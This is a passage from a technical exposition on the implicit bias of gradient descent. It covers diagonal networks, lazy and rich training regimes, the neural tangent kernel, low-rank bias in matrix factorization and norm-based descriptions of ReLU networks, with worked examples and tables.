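because Q is convex and its derivative with respect to w_i is arcsinh(w_i/(2α²)).

When α is large, each term of Q is close to w_i²/(4α²), so training converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. When α is tiny, each term is close to |w_i|·ln(1/α²), so training converges to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimizing this sum, the ℓ1 norm, tends to give sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero.

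For the single example with input (1, 2) and target 5, training ends at w1 = 2α²·sinh(c) and w2 = 2α²·sinh(2c), where c is set by w1 + 2·w2 = 5. The ratio w2/w1 is 2·cosh(c). For large α, c is near zero and the ratio is near 2, so the solution is close to (1, 2). As α shrinks toward zero, c and the ratio grow without limit, and the solution approaches (0, 2.5).

| α | w1 | w2 | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values |
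|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.51 |

Every row fits the example perfectly, and which one predicts best depends on the true rule. If that rule uses only r of the d inputs, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r·ln d random examples to generalize well, while the Euclidean solution needs on the order of d. But if the true weights were (1, 2), the large initialization would be the right choice.

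Woodworth and colleagues could guarantee a nearly minimal ℓ1 norm only for exponentially small α. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) gives the exact rate for a fixed dataset with a unique ℓ1 solution. The error shrinks like (α²)^(1−ϱ), where ϱ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. In the example ϱ is ½, so the error is proportional to α, as the last two rows of the table show. In the paper's experiments with noisy data, ϱ was very close to 1, and the error fell only slowly as α shrank. Deeper diagonal networks, with w_i = u_i^D − v_i^D and D at least 3, avoid this slow decrease because their error is proportional to α^D.

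The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter when α is large. If u1 and v1 start at 2α while u2 and v2 start at α, the large-α limit moves from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), but the small-α limit is still (0, 2.5). But Min and colleagues describe diagonal networks with three or more layers, including one layer that starts at zero, where the small-scale limit does depend on the relative sizes.

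An ordinary linear model ends at the interpolating weights nearest its start. For the diagonal network, Woodworth and colleagues show that the nearest interpolating weights (u, v) give the correct solution in the limits of large and small α, but the wrong one for intermediate α.

### The neural tangent kernel and lazy training

A gradient step on one example also changes the network's output on other inputs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much. For inputs x and x′ it is

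K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ; x)·∇f(θ; x′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. A small step of size η on example x′ changes the output at x by −η·K(x, x′) times the slope of the loss at x′.

For the diagonal network, K(x, x′) = 4 Σ_i (u_i² + v_i²)·x_i·x′_i. With α = 10, the factor u_2² + v_2² grows only from 200 to about 200.01, and u_2 from 10 to 10.05. With α = 0.1, the factors for both inputs start at 0.02, but the first grows to 0.16 and the second to 2.42. Training on the data therefore makes the network respond about 15 times as strongly to the second input as to the first.

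The first case is an example of the lazy, or kernel, regime. The weights barely move, so the network stays close to its linearization,

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point. This model is linear in the weights, though usually not in x. The earlier result for linear models therefore applies, and training ends at the interpolating weights nearest θ₀, which corresponds to a least-norm solution in a space of functions that the NTK defines. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the NTK changes along with the network's internal features.

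Very wide networks are lazy under standard scaling because many small changes add up. Take a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j·ReLU(b_j·x),

whose weights start at sizes that don't depend on m. If every term in the sum changes by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by m·δ/√m = √m·δ. To change the output by 1, each term needs to change by only 1/√m, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. With a prefactor of 1/m instead, each term has to change by 1 however wide the network is, so the features must change too.

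Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that the neural tangent kernel stays constant during training in the limit where the widths of all hidden layers go to infinity. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states the theorem for training up to a fixed time.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) argues that the underlying cause is scale rather than width. Suppose a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a factor s. In a fixed training time, the weights move a distance proportional to 1/s, so when s is large, the model's gradient hardly changes. This holds for essentially any smooth model, including small ones. In a homogeneous network, larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger s, provided the starting output stays small.

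### Moving between the regimes

The output factor alone can switch a network from one regime to the other. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 ReLU units is trained to match the output of a network with three. With an output factor of 0.1, the units' weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. With a factor of 30, the weights hardly change, although the loss still falls.

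The balance between layers also affects whether training is lazy or rich. Since u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v), the diagonal network is also a product of two layers, with weights a = u + v and b = u − v. If u = v = α at initialization, then a = 2α and b = 0, and the conserved quantity a² − b² equals 4α². The layers are therefore very unequal in the lazy limit of large α. If a and b start small and equal instead, training is rich.

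The balance of scale between layers can also change the solution within the lazy regime. Woodworth and colleagues fitted a ReLU network of 10,000 units to points with one-dimensional inputs. When the initial weights were large, the network learned smooth curves whose shape depended on how the scale was divided between the layers. It joined the points with nearly straight segments when the weights started small, regardless of the division.

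Maximal-update parametrization (µP) keeps wide networks in the rich regime. Standard initialization gives the output layer weights of size about 1/√m, where m is the width, while µP reduces them to about 1/m. It also adjusts each layer's learning rate so that features keep changing at any width. Simon and colleagues explain that any such scaling of weights and learning rates that neither diverges nor makes training trivial either behaves like µP or leaves the features frozen.

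Under µP, the best learning rate stays nearly the same as width grows, whereas under standard scaling it falls. Practitioners using µP can therefore tune the rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The theory behind µP concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why this transfer works so well at the widths people use.

### What each regime costs and gains

The lazy regime is much easier to analyse. Under suitable conditions, the training loss provably falls exponentially fast, and the final predictions have an explicit formula. The kernel's eigenvalues determine which parts of a target the network fits first. Simon and colleagues write that because lazy models can't learn features, they often overestimate how many examples real networks need. They also cite evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly lazy, so the regime may matter in practice.

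Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with lazy versions on CIFAR-10, using an output factor of 10 million for the lazy ones.

| Network (widened) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did not come close to fitting the training data, so most of this gap comes from slow, badly conditioned training rather than from reaching a worse interpolating solution. Other linear methods with fixed features reached up to 84.2 percent test accuracy on the same task.

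In an MNIST experiment by Woodworth and colleagues, every network reached 100 percent training accuracy, which better isolates the effect of which solution training reaches. They scaled the standard starting weights of a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units by different factors and tuned the learning rate for each. Test error was about 1.4 percent for factors up to 2 and about 2.4 percent for factors of 50 or more. Training only the output layer gave 2.7 percent, so the networks with large starting weights gained little from training their hidden units.

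Very small starting weights slow training. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, and the closer training starts to it, the longer it takes to move away. In experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, standard initialization put networks just outside the lazy regime, which they suggest is a good compromise between generalization and ease of training.

### Limits of the mirror-flow description

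The derivation for the diagonal network worked because the product u_i·v_i is conserved, which lets us write u_i² + v_i² in terms of w_i alone. In general, the matrix that multiplies the gradient with respect to w must depend only on w and the starting point, and must be the inverse of a convex function's matrix of second derivatives. Min and colleagues point out that only very specific network structures meet these conditions.

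A similar transition can occur even where the derivation fails. Woodworth and colleagues trained a product of two matrices to fit 60 entries of a rank-1, 10-by-10 matrix, a problem that their theorems don't cover. Small starting weights led to a solution with nearly the smallest nuclear norm. Large starting weights left the product's unobserved entries close to their initial values.

### Persistence of initialization

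Mirror flow also assumes infinitely small steps and no noise. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting scale still matters after realistic training. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales, with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds for each combination. All runs in this main grid used an initial learning rate of 0.001 and lasted 300 epochs. They measured "initialization memory", the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across starting scales.

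With plain SGD and batches of 128, accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although training accuracy exceeded 99.5 percent at every scale. The gap between the best and worst scales was 26.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for Adam and 4.0 for Muon under the same conditions.

The earlier example of a product of two weights, a·b, suggests why optimizers differ. Each SGD step shrinks the conserved quantity a² − b² by an amount proportional to η². Smaller batches strengthen this effect by making the gradients noisier, so Das and colleagues measure its total over K steps by K·η²/B, where B is the batch size. The table gives K·η²/B for plain SGD, ignoring the gradual decay of the learning rate.

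| Batch size | Initial learning rate | Epochs | K·η²/B | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |

Training for much longer at a low learning rate changed almost nothing, while a higher rate with small batches removed more than half the gap.

Weight decay acts faster because it shrinks a² − b² by an amount proportional to η, not η². With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a decay strength of 0.001 left a gap of 17.4 points, while 0.005 reduced it to less than 1 point. Adam also changes a² − b² at first order, because it divides the gradients of a and b by different numbers, so their effects no longer cancel. A standard SGD recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, reduced the gap to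 zero and reached 94.2 percent test accuracy.

Das and colleagues conclude that the same mechanisms erase the influence of initialization and produce good generalization. Their results fit this view, but the standard recipe changes several settings at once. The networks also use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to a standard spread. Scaling up the weights just before it leaves the function unchanged but makes later gradient steps smaller relative to the weights. The large gap under SGD may therefore be partly due to slower effective training, and not only to the transition from rich to lazy training. In ResNets with 56 and 110 layers, large starting scales increasingly prevented the network from fitting the training data at all.

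A gap of zero shows only that average accuracy no longer depends on the starting scale, but networks with equal accuracy can still compute different functions.

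## Rank in matrix factorization and deep linear networks

The diagonal linear network reaches sparse solutions when its starting weights are small. Similarly, gradient descent on a product of full weight matrices tends to reach a low-rank product when the starting weights are small, even though the loss has no penalty on rank.

### Rank and matrix completion

Every matrix acts on a vector by rotating it (possibly with a reflection), stretching it along perpendicular axes, and rotating it again. The stretching factors are the singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. In a matrix of rank r, every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows.

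One matrix completion problem is to predict the missing ratings in the MovieLens 100K dataset, which contains about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, or about 6 percent of the full table. Any numbers in the empty cells are consistent with the known ratings, so choosing among them requires an assumption. The usual assumption is that the full table has low rank, which would be true if a few shared tastes explained everyone's ratings.

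Singular values rarely become exactly zero during training, so researchers measure effective rank rather than exact rank, and they define it in different ways. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, divide the nuclear norm by the largest singular value. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) divides each squared singular value by the sum of the squares to get probabilities p_i, then takes exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). For singular values of 3 and 1, the first definition gives 1.33 and the second 1.38. If the two singular values are equal, both definitions give 2.

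### Why factoring changes the solution

Suppose the unknown n-by-n matrix W is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so that its eigenvalues are also its singular values. Any such matrix can be written as U·Uᵀ, where U is n by n. Training U instead of W therefore doesn't change which of these matrices the model can express. The same holds when a general matrix is written as a product of two full-width factors.

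Factoring changes how training treats the unknown entries. The loss doesn't depend on them, so gradient descent directly on W leaves them at their starting values. In the factored model, entry (i, j) of W is the inner product of rows i and j of U, so adjusting row i of U to fit one known entry also changes the other entries in row i and column i of W.

The problem can be solved exactly for a 2-by-2 matrix W whose off-diagonal entries are known to be 1 and whose diagonal entries are unknown. Gradient descent on W from zero leaves the diagonal at 0, so both singular values are 1. For gradient flow on U from W = αI, where I is the identity matrix, a formula in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* gives diagonal entries α·cosh(s) and off-diagonal entries α·sinh(s), where s grows until α·sinh(s) = 1. The diagonal entries therefore end at √(1 + α²). With α = 0.01, the singular values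 are about 2.00005 and 0.00005, so W is almost exactly the all-ones matrix, which has rank one.

The same work compares three solutions on MovieLens, holding out ten ratings per user as a test.

| Method | Test error | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on W | 1.000 | 20,912 |
| Gradient descent on two factors, small start | 0.263 | 8,876 |
| Direct minimization of the nuclear norm | 0.288 | 8,391 |

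### How singular values grow

The mechanism is easiest to see when every entry of the target W* is known. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu work through this case with the loss ¼‖UUᵀ − W*‖², using the Frobenius norm. Gradient flow then gives dU/dt = (W* − UUᵀ)U, and the rest follows in four steps:

1. By the product rule, dW/dt = (W* − W)W + W(W* − W).
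2. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of W*, the target is diagonal, with entries μ_i. If W starts at αI, it is diagonal too and stays so. Each diagonal entry σ then evolves separately, according to dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ).
3. While σ is much smaller than μ, this is close to dσ/dt = 2μσ, so σ grows exponentially, as αe^(2μt). As σ approaches μ, the factor μ − σ goes to zero and the growth stops.
4. The exact solution is σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt)).

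The exponential αe^(2μt) reaches 1 at t = ln(1/α)/(2μ), which is roughly when the component appears. For α = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/α) is 13.8, so a component of strength 3 appears at about t = 2.3 and one of strength 1 at about t = 6.9.

| Time t | Component of strength 3 | Component of strength 1 | Effective rank (nuclear norm / largest singular value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.00 |
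| 2.3 | 0.74 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 6.9 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Stopping training at t = 4 leaves a nearly rank-one matrix, although the exact rank is 2 throughout. A smaller α lengthens this stage, because both appearance times grow in proportion to ln(1/α). When every entry is known, training passes through the low-rank stage and continues toward W*. In matrix completion, training can end in such a stage if a low-rank matrix already fits the known entries.

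Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had derived the same growth equation for a linear network with one hidden layer. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights are suitably aligned, the network learns the singular components of the input-output correlation matrix independently, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. They also trained a nonlinear network with tanh units on 32 items with 1,000 features generated from a tree-shaped hierarchy. Its learning curves resembled those of the linear network, but Saxe and colleagues warn that the match probably depends on the task.

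Wang and Chou study how robust the low-rank stage is to finite steps and noise. An earlier theorem gives a range of training steps in which the effective rank stays close to that of the target's best rank-L approximation. They derive conditions under which this range exists, which require the L-th eigenvalue to be sufficiently larger than the next one, relative to the starting scale and step size. They also prove that the range still exists when small additive noise is present in the target, with an error that depends on the size of the noise.

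The growth formula suggests why. Noise adds weak components to the target, and weak components appear late. In the example above, a component of strength 0.1 would still be below 0.02 at t = 50. But the analysis assumes that every entry of the noisy matrix is known, so it doesn't show that completion from a few noisy entries is equally stable.

### Depth sharpens the separation

Using more factors, W = W_N···W_1, widens the gaps between singular values. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Cohen and colleagues prove that each singular value σ of the product changes at a rate of N·σ^(2−2/N) times the decrease in loss per unit increase in σ. They assume gradient flow and balanced layers, meaning W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) = W_jW_jᵀ at the start, which is approximately true when all weights start near zero. The multiplier is 1 for a single matrix, 2σ for two factors and 3σ^(4/3)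 for three. Small singular values therefore change more slowly relative to large ones as depth increases.

The table shows the size of the effect for two components with slopes held fixed at 3 and 1, which is a good approximation while both components are small. It lists how large the weaker component is when the stronger one reaches 1.

| Depth N | Both start at 10⁻³ | Both start at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
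| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |

With two factors, the weaker component is α^(1−μ₂/μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the slopes, so the exponent is small when the slopes are similar. In a 20-by-20 completion problem from Li, Luo and Lyu, the two largest initial slopes are 6.23 and 5.41, which gives an exponent of about 0.13. Making the second component ten times smaller would require a starting matrix about 40 million times smaller. With three or more factors, the weaker component is proportional to α. Li, Luo and Lyu prove a bound of order α for the final solution when a rank-one matrix fits the data and every factor starts as a multiple of the identity.

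In their experiments, deeper models reached low-rank solutions from a starting scale of about 10⁻³, while two-factor models had to start from a much smaller scale. Deeper models also train more slowly from a small start. In the calculation above with a start of 10⁻⁶, the stronger component reaches 1 at t = 33 with three factors, compared with t = 2.3 with two. The benefit of depth also levels off, since using more than three factors doesn't improve the order of the bound.

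### Nuclear norm or greedy rank

Each measurement of W is a weighted sum of its entries, with the weights arranged in a symmetric matrix A_i. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* proves its nuclear-norm conjecture, for gradient flow from a vanishingly small start, in the special case where these matrices commute (A_iA_j = A_jA_i) and W starts as a multiple of the identity. Commuting symmetric matrices share a basis of eigenvectors, and in that basis only the diagonal of W affects the measurements. The problem then reduces to a diagonal network with weights u_i², and the smallest nuclear norm becomes the smallest ℓ1 norm.

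Most completion problems fall outside this case. For instance, the matrices used to read off entries (1, 2) and (1, 3) don't commute. The researchers therefore also ran a numerical search on 3-by-3 matrices with four known entries, trying 10 values for each known entry across 15 patterns. With small initializations, most runs ended at a solution whose nuclear norm was close to the smallest possible.

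The rival account, greedy low-rank learning, describes the path instead of a norm. Li, Luo and Lyu define it as an algorithm:

1. Start from the zero matrix.
2. Find the direction in which adding a small rank-one component lowers the loss fastest, and add a tiny component in that direction.
3. Run gradient descent with the rank limited to the number of components added so far, until it stops making progress.
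4. If the result minimizes the loss, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Gradient flow follows this path because near zero it behaves like dU/dt = QU, where Q is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W at W = 0. The component of U along Q's top eigenvector grows fastest and soon dominates. When the resulting rank-one matrix can't fit the data, gradient flow slows near a saddle, and a second component starts to grow in the same way.

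This first phase explains the earlier 4-by-4 counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. The known entries, with question marks for the unknown ones, are:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| ? | ? | 1 | 100 |
| ? | ? | 100 | ? |
| 1 | 100 | ? | ? |
| 100 | ? | ? | ? |

During the first phase, W has the form vvᵀ with v = (x, y, x, y). Fitting the data requires x² = 1 and xy = 100, so v ends at (1, 100, 1, 100) or its negative. Training then stops with W at rank one and some unknown entries equal to 10,000, whereas the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has no entry above 100.

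Results on random completion problems also support the greedy account. With many known entries, the lowest-rank and lowest-nuclear-norm solutions coincide, so only problems with few known entries can distinguish the two accounts. Arora and colleagues tested such problems with 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Gradient descent reached a lower effective rank than nuclear-norm minimization but a higher nuclear norm, and the difference was larger with three factors than with two. The MovieLens results above show a similar gap in nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues also found that, with two factors, smaller initializations strengthened the tendency toward low rank, which suggests that such a gap is not due to too large an initialization.

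Li, Luo and Lyu compared the paths of gradient descent and the greedy algorithm on 20-by-20 matrices of rank 3. As the starting scale shrank, the path of gradient descent approached the greedy path. In a related test with about a quarter of the entries known, the greedy algorithm recovered the whole matrix, while nuclear-norm minimization did not.

The theory is less complete than these experiments. Li, Luo and Lyu prove the equivalence for the first phase if the largest eigenvalue of Q is positive and unique, but their proof for later phases assumes technical conditions that they expect to hold in general. Greedy learning also doesn't always find the lowest possible rank, because it adds a component whenever it gets stuck, even if another matrix of the current rank would fit the data. Low rank helps prediction only if the true matrix is close to low rank.

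### Low rank from weight decay

Weight decay also produces low rank, but through an explicit penalty. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study the loss ‖M − W_L···W_1‖² + (λ/L)·Σ‖W_i‖², where M is a fully known target. The penalty for producing a singular value σ in the product is smallest when each of the L factors has a singular value of σ^(1/L), and it then equals λσ^(2/L). Weight decay on the factors therefore amounts to a penalty of λ·Σσ^(2/L) on their product. For two factors this is λ times the nuclear norm, and with more factors it gets closer to λ times the rank.

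The minimum doesn't depend on the starting point. Kamber and Parhi prove that the product at the minimum is unique for almost every target and that it is zero when λ is large enough. For two factors, the minimum reduces every singular value of the target by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 3, singular values of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0. This solution has rank exactly one however long training continues, but it underestimates the strong component. Gradient flow without weight decay learns the strong component fully and then, given enough time, the weak one.

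Weight decay and small initialization can favour different ranks. In the 4-by-4 example, the global minimum under vanishingly small weight decay is the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which has rank 2, while gradient flow from a tiny initialization gives a rank-1 solution. An experiment that combines the two therefore can't by itself show which one caused the low rank.

### Nonlinear networks

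For nonlinear networks, the clearest results about rank also involve weight decay. Jacot's *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) extends rank to nonlinear functions through the "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions to which the input can be reduced while still determining the function's output. With weight decay and very large depth, the global minimum fits the training data with approximately the smallest possible rank. This rank may be lower than the true function's, because a function of rank one can fit a finite training set even when the true function has higher rank. Gradient descent also need not reach this minimum.

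According to *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), Huh and colleagues argued in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2022) that deep networks have an inductive bias toward low-rank solutions. Garrod and colleagues found lower effective rank in deeper classifiers, which is consistent with this. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* reports that in networks with one hidden layer trained in the rich regime, the effective rank of the first layer's weights dropped sharply toward the end of training on four datasets.

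Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* that gradient descent mostly changes one block of the first-layer weight matrix, in coordinates that depend only on the starting weights and the first gradient. The result applies to a network with d inputs, one hidden layer and K outputs, where K is less than d/2. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, on squared error, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a small starting matrix whose singular values are all equal. With 32 inputs, 32 hidden units and 4 outputs, the block would be 8 by 8 and contain 64 of the matrix's 1,024 entries.

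The theorem limits how much the other entries can change in each step. The limit is tight only if the gradient's K main directions stay close to their initial ones and its remaining singular values are small. In experiments that matched the assumptions, the main block accounted for almost all of the change. Xu and colleagues observed similar concentration in deeper networks trained with SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon, though it was weaker with ReLU units than with smooth ones. They also built networks whose weight matrices were restricted to the predicted directions from the start. On Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, these networks classified images nearly as well as unrestricted ones.

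The final weights are the starting weights plus the change made by training, so a low-rank change produces a nearly low-rank matrix only if the starting weights are small. With larger random starting weights, the final matrix can have full rank even when training has altered only a few directions.

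## Norms on functions, and whether any norm is enough

Rank in its usual sense applies only to linear maps. Representation cost applies to any function a network can compute. It is the smallest weight norm with which the architecture can express the function f:

R(f) = the minimum of ½‖θ‖² over all weights θ for which the network computes f.

Training with weight decay minimizes L(θ) + λ·½‖θ‖². If smaller weights can compute the same function, they give the same loss at a lower penalty. Minimizing over weights is therefore equivalent to choosing the function f that minimizes its loss plus λR(f), where R(f) is the smallest value of ½‖θ‖² among all weights that compute f. R depends on the architecture, even though the formula for the weight penalty does not.

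### Networks with one input

In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) calculated the smallest weight norm needed to represent a given function with a ReLU network that has one input and one hidden layer of unlimited width. Their norm excludes biases.

A hidden unit contributes a·ReLU(w·x − b) to the output. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves this contribution unchanged. Among all such versions, ½(a² + w²) is smallest when |a| = |w|, and it then equals |a·w|. This is also the amount by which the unit changes the function's slope at its kink, the point where the unit switches on or off. Adding up the units gives the total change of slope, with a correction for functions that have a steep overall trend:

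R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

For a piecewise-linear function, the integral is the sum of the slope changes. The second term matters for a function such as f(x) = x, which has no kinks but still needs two units, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and so has a norm of 2.

The table compares two functions that pass through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The first joins the points with straight segments, and the second also passes through (0.5, 2). Both continue with the same slope beyond the outer points.

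| Fit | Slopes, left to right | Total change of slope | Sum of end slopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| With detour | 4, −2, −1 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring points with straight segments gives the lowest norm, with suitable slopes beyond the outer points, but other functions can have the same norm. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the segments have slopes 0, 1 and 2. The function 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) also passes through these points, but its slope jumps directly from 0 to 2. Both functions have norm 2. In an experiment with ten points and slight weight decay, networks with 20 and 100 hidden units both reached the lowest possible norm but computed different functions.

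### Kernel norms

In the lazy regime, training minimizes a kernel norm, which adds up squares instead of absolute values. The simplest case is a network whose hidden units are fixed and whose output weights start at zero. Suppose it has three hidden units, with input weights of 1 and kinks at 1, 1.5 and 2, and has to fit the same four points.

| Output weights at kinks 1, 1.5 and 2 | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
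|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 2 | 1.33 |

Gradient descent on squared error finds the solution that spreads the change of slope evenly over the available units. With many units, this produces a smooth curve. Spreading the change doesn't lower the representation cost, so minimizing that cost allows solutions with a few sharp kinks.

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, prove that no choice of kernel can reproduce this cost. Every kernel norm comes from an inner product, so it satisfies ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². Take two ReLU units with kinks in different places, each with a cost of 1. Their sum and their difference both cost 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. (This version of the cost doesn't count a linear term in the function.)

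### More inputs and more layers

A ReLU unit's kink becomes a crease along a line when there are two inputs, and along a hyperplane when there are more. For a function of d inputs, Ongie and colleagues express the cost through the Radon transform, which gives the function's integral over every hyperplane. If d is odd and the function is smooth enough, the cost is proportional to the total absolute value of the transform's (d + 1)-th derivative as the hyperplanes shift sideways. For d = 1, this is again the total change of slope.

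Narrowing a bump to a tenth of its width, while keeping its height the same, makes its norm ten times as large. A function that fits each training example with its own narrow spike therefore has a large norm.

Some simple-looking functions have infinite norm. One is the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), whose creases stop at its base, whereas the crease of a single ReLU unit runs across the whole plane. Networks with one hidden layer, however wide, cannot approximate the pyramid arbitrarily well while their weight norm stays bounded. A network with two hidden layers can represent it exactly. Four units in the first layer are enough to compute |x₁| and |x₂|, and one unit in the second layer subtracts both from 1 and applies the ReLU.

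In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2020) consider fitting data by minimizing a loss plus this penalty over a very large space of functions, including ones that no finite network computes. They prove that one of the minimizers is always a network with one hidden layer, no more hidden units than training examples, and an added linear function. The classical theorem for kernel methods also gives a solution with one term per example, but the training inputs fix those terms in advance, whereas fitting a network also determines where its creases go. Parhi and Nowak also bound the error on new data for classifiers whose penalty stays below a given limit.

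*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* shows that, as depth grows, the smallest squared weight norm needed to represent a function, divided by the number of layers, tends to a value between two ranks of the function. The upper one is the bottleneck rank from the previous section. If it is k, the first few layers can compress the input to k numbers, the middle layers can simply carry those numbers along, and the last few can compute the output. Each middle layer has a squared norm of k, and in a very deep network these layers account for nearly all of the total squared norm.

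The lower value is the Jacobian rank, the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The two ranks differ for a function that squeezes a ring-shaped region onto a closed loop. Its Jacobian rank is 1, because the output can only move along the loop. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because no single continuously varying number can mark every position on a loop. The paper conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

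### When gradient descent finds the least-norm function

These results describe functions with the smallest norm, but most don't address whether gradient descent finds one. Weight decay penalizes the norm in the objective, but training may not reach the global minimum. Without weight decay, Lyu and Li's theorem for the logistic loss guarantees only a KKT point, which can be a poor solution.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, close this gap for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. They prove that if the initial units cover all directions, gradient flow on the logistic loss converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to the variation norm, a version of representation cost that also counts biases. The condition ensures that no useful direction is missing at the start, as one was in the earlier example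 of a poor KKT point, where the more useful coordinate had zero weights and so could never grow.

The theorem assumes that the relative sizes of the units in each direction settle down during training, an assumption Chizat and Bach could not prove. It gives no estimate of the width or training time needed. It covers squared ReLU units in full, but ordinary ReLU units only in an idealized setting with stronger assumptions.

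In their experiments, ordinary ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units behaved as the theory suggests. When the class depended on only 2 of 15 inputs, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer, which leads to a kernel norm. In another run, with two inputs and very large initial weights, the network first approached the maximum-margin classifier for its initial NTK and later moved to the one for the variation norm. Lazy training can therefore be temporary with the logistic loss, because the weights keep growing.

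### A problem in which every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen prove that a norm cannot always explain which solution gradient descent finds for squared error, even if the norm can change with the architecture. Their counterexample is matrix factorization on a 2-by-2 completion problem, where W12 = W21 = 1, W22 = 0, and W11 is unknown.

Every exact solution has determinant W11·0 − 1·1 = −1. The determinant's absolute value is the product of the two singular values, so that product is 1. At W11 = 0 both singular values are 1 and the nuclear norm is 2, its minimum. As W11 grows, one singular value grows roughly like W11 and the other shrinks roughly like 1/W11, so the matrix approaches rank one without reaching it. Moving W11 toward 0 therefore lowers the norm but takes the matrix further from rank one.

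Training settles the conflict through the sign of the determinant:

1. W is a product of two or more matrices, trained by gradient flow from balanced starting weights. Each singular value then changes at a rate that vanishes as the value approaches zero, so a positive singular value never reaches zero.
2. The determinant therefore never reaches zero either, and it keeps its initial sign. Suppose this sign is positive.
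3. Then W11·W22 > W12·W21 throughout training.
4. Fitting the data brings W12 and W21 close to 1 and W22 close to 0. If W12 = W21 = 1 and W22 has fallen to 0.01, W11 must exceed 100. If W22 has fallen to 0.001, W11 must exceed 1,000.

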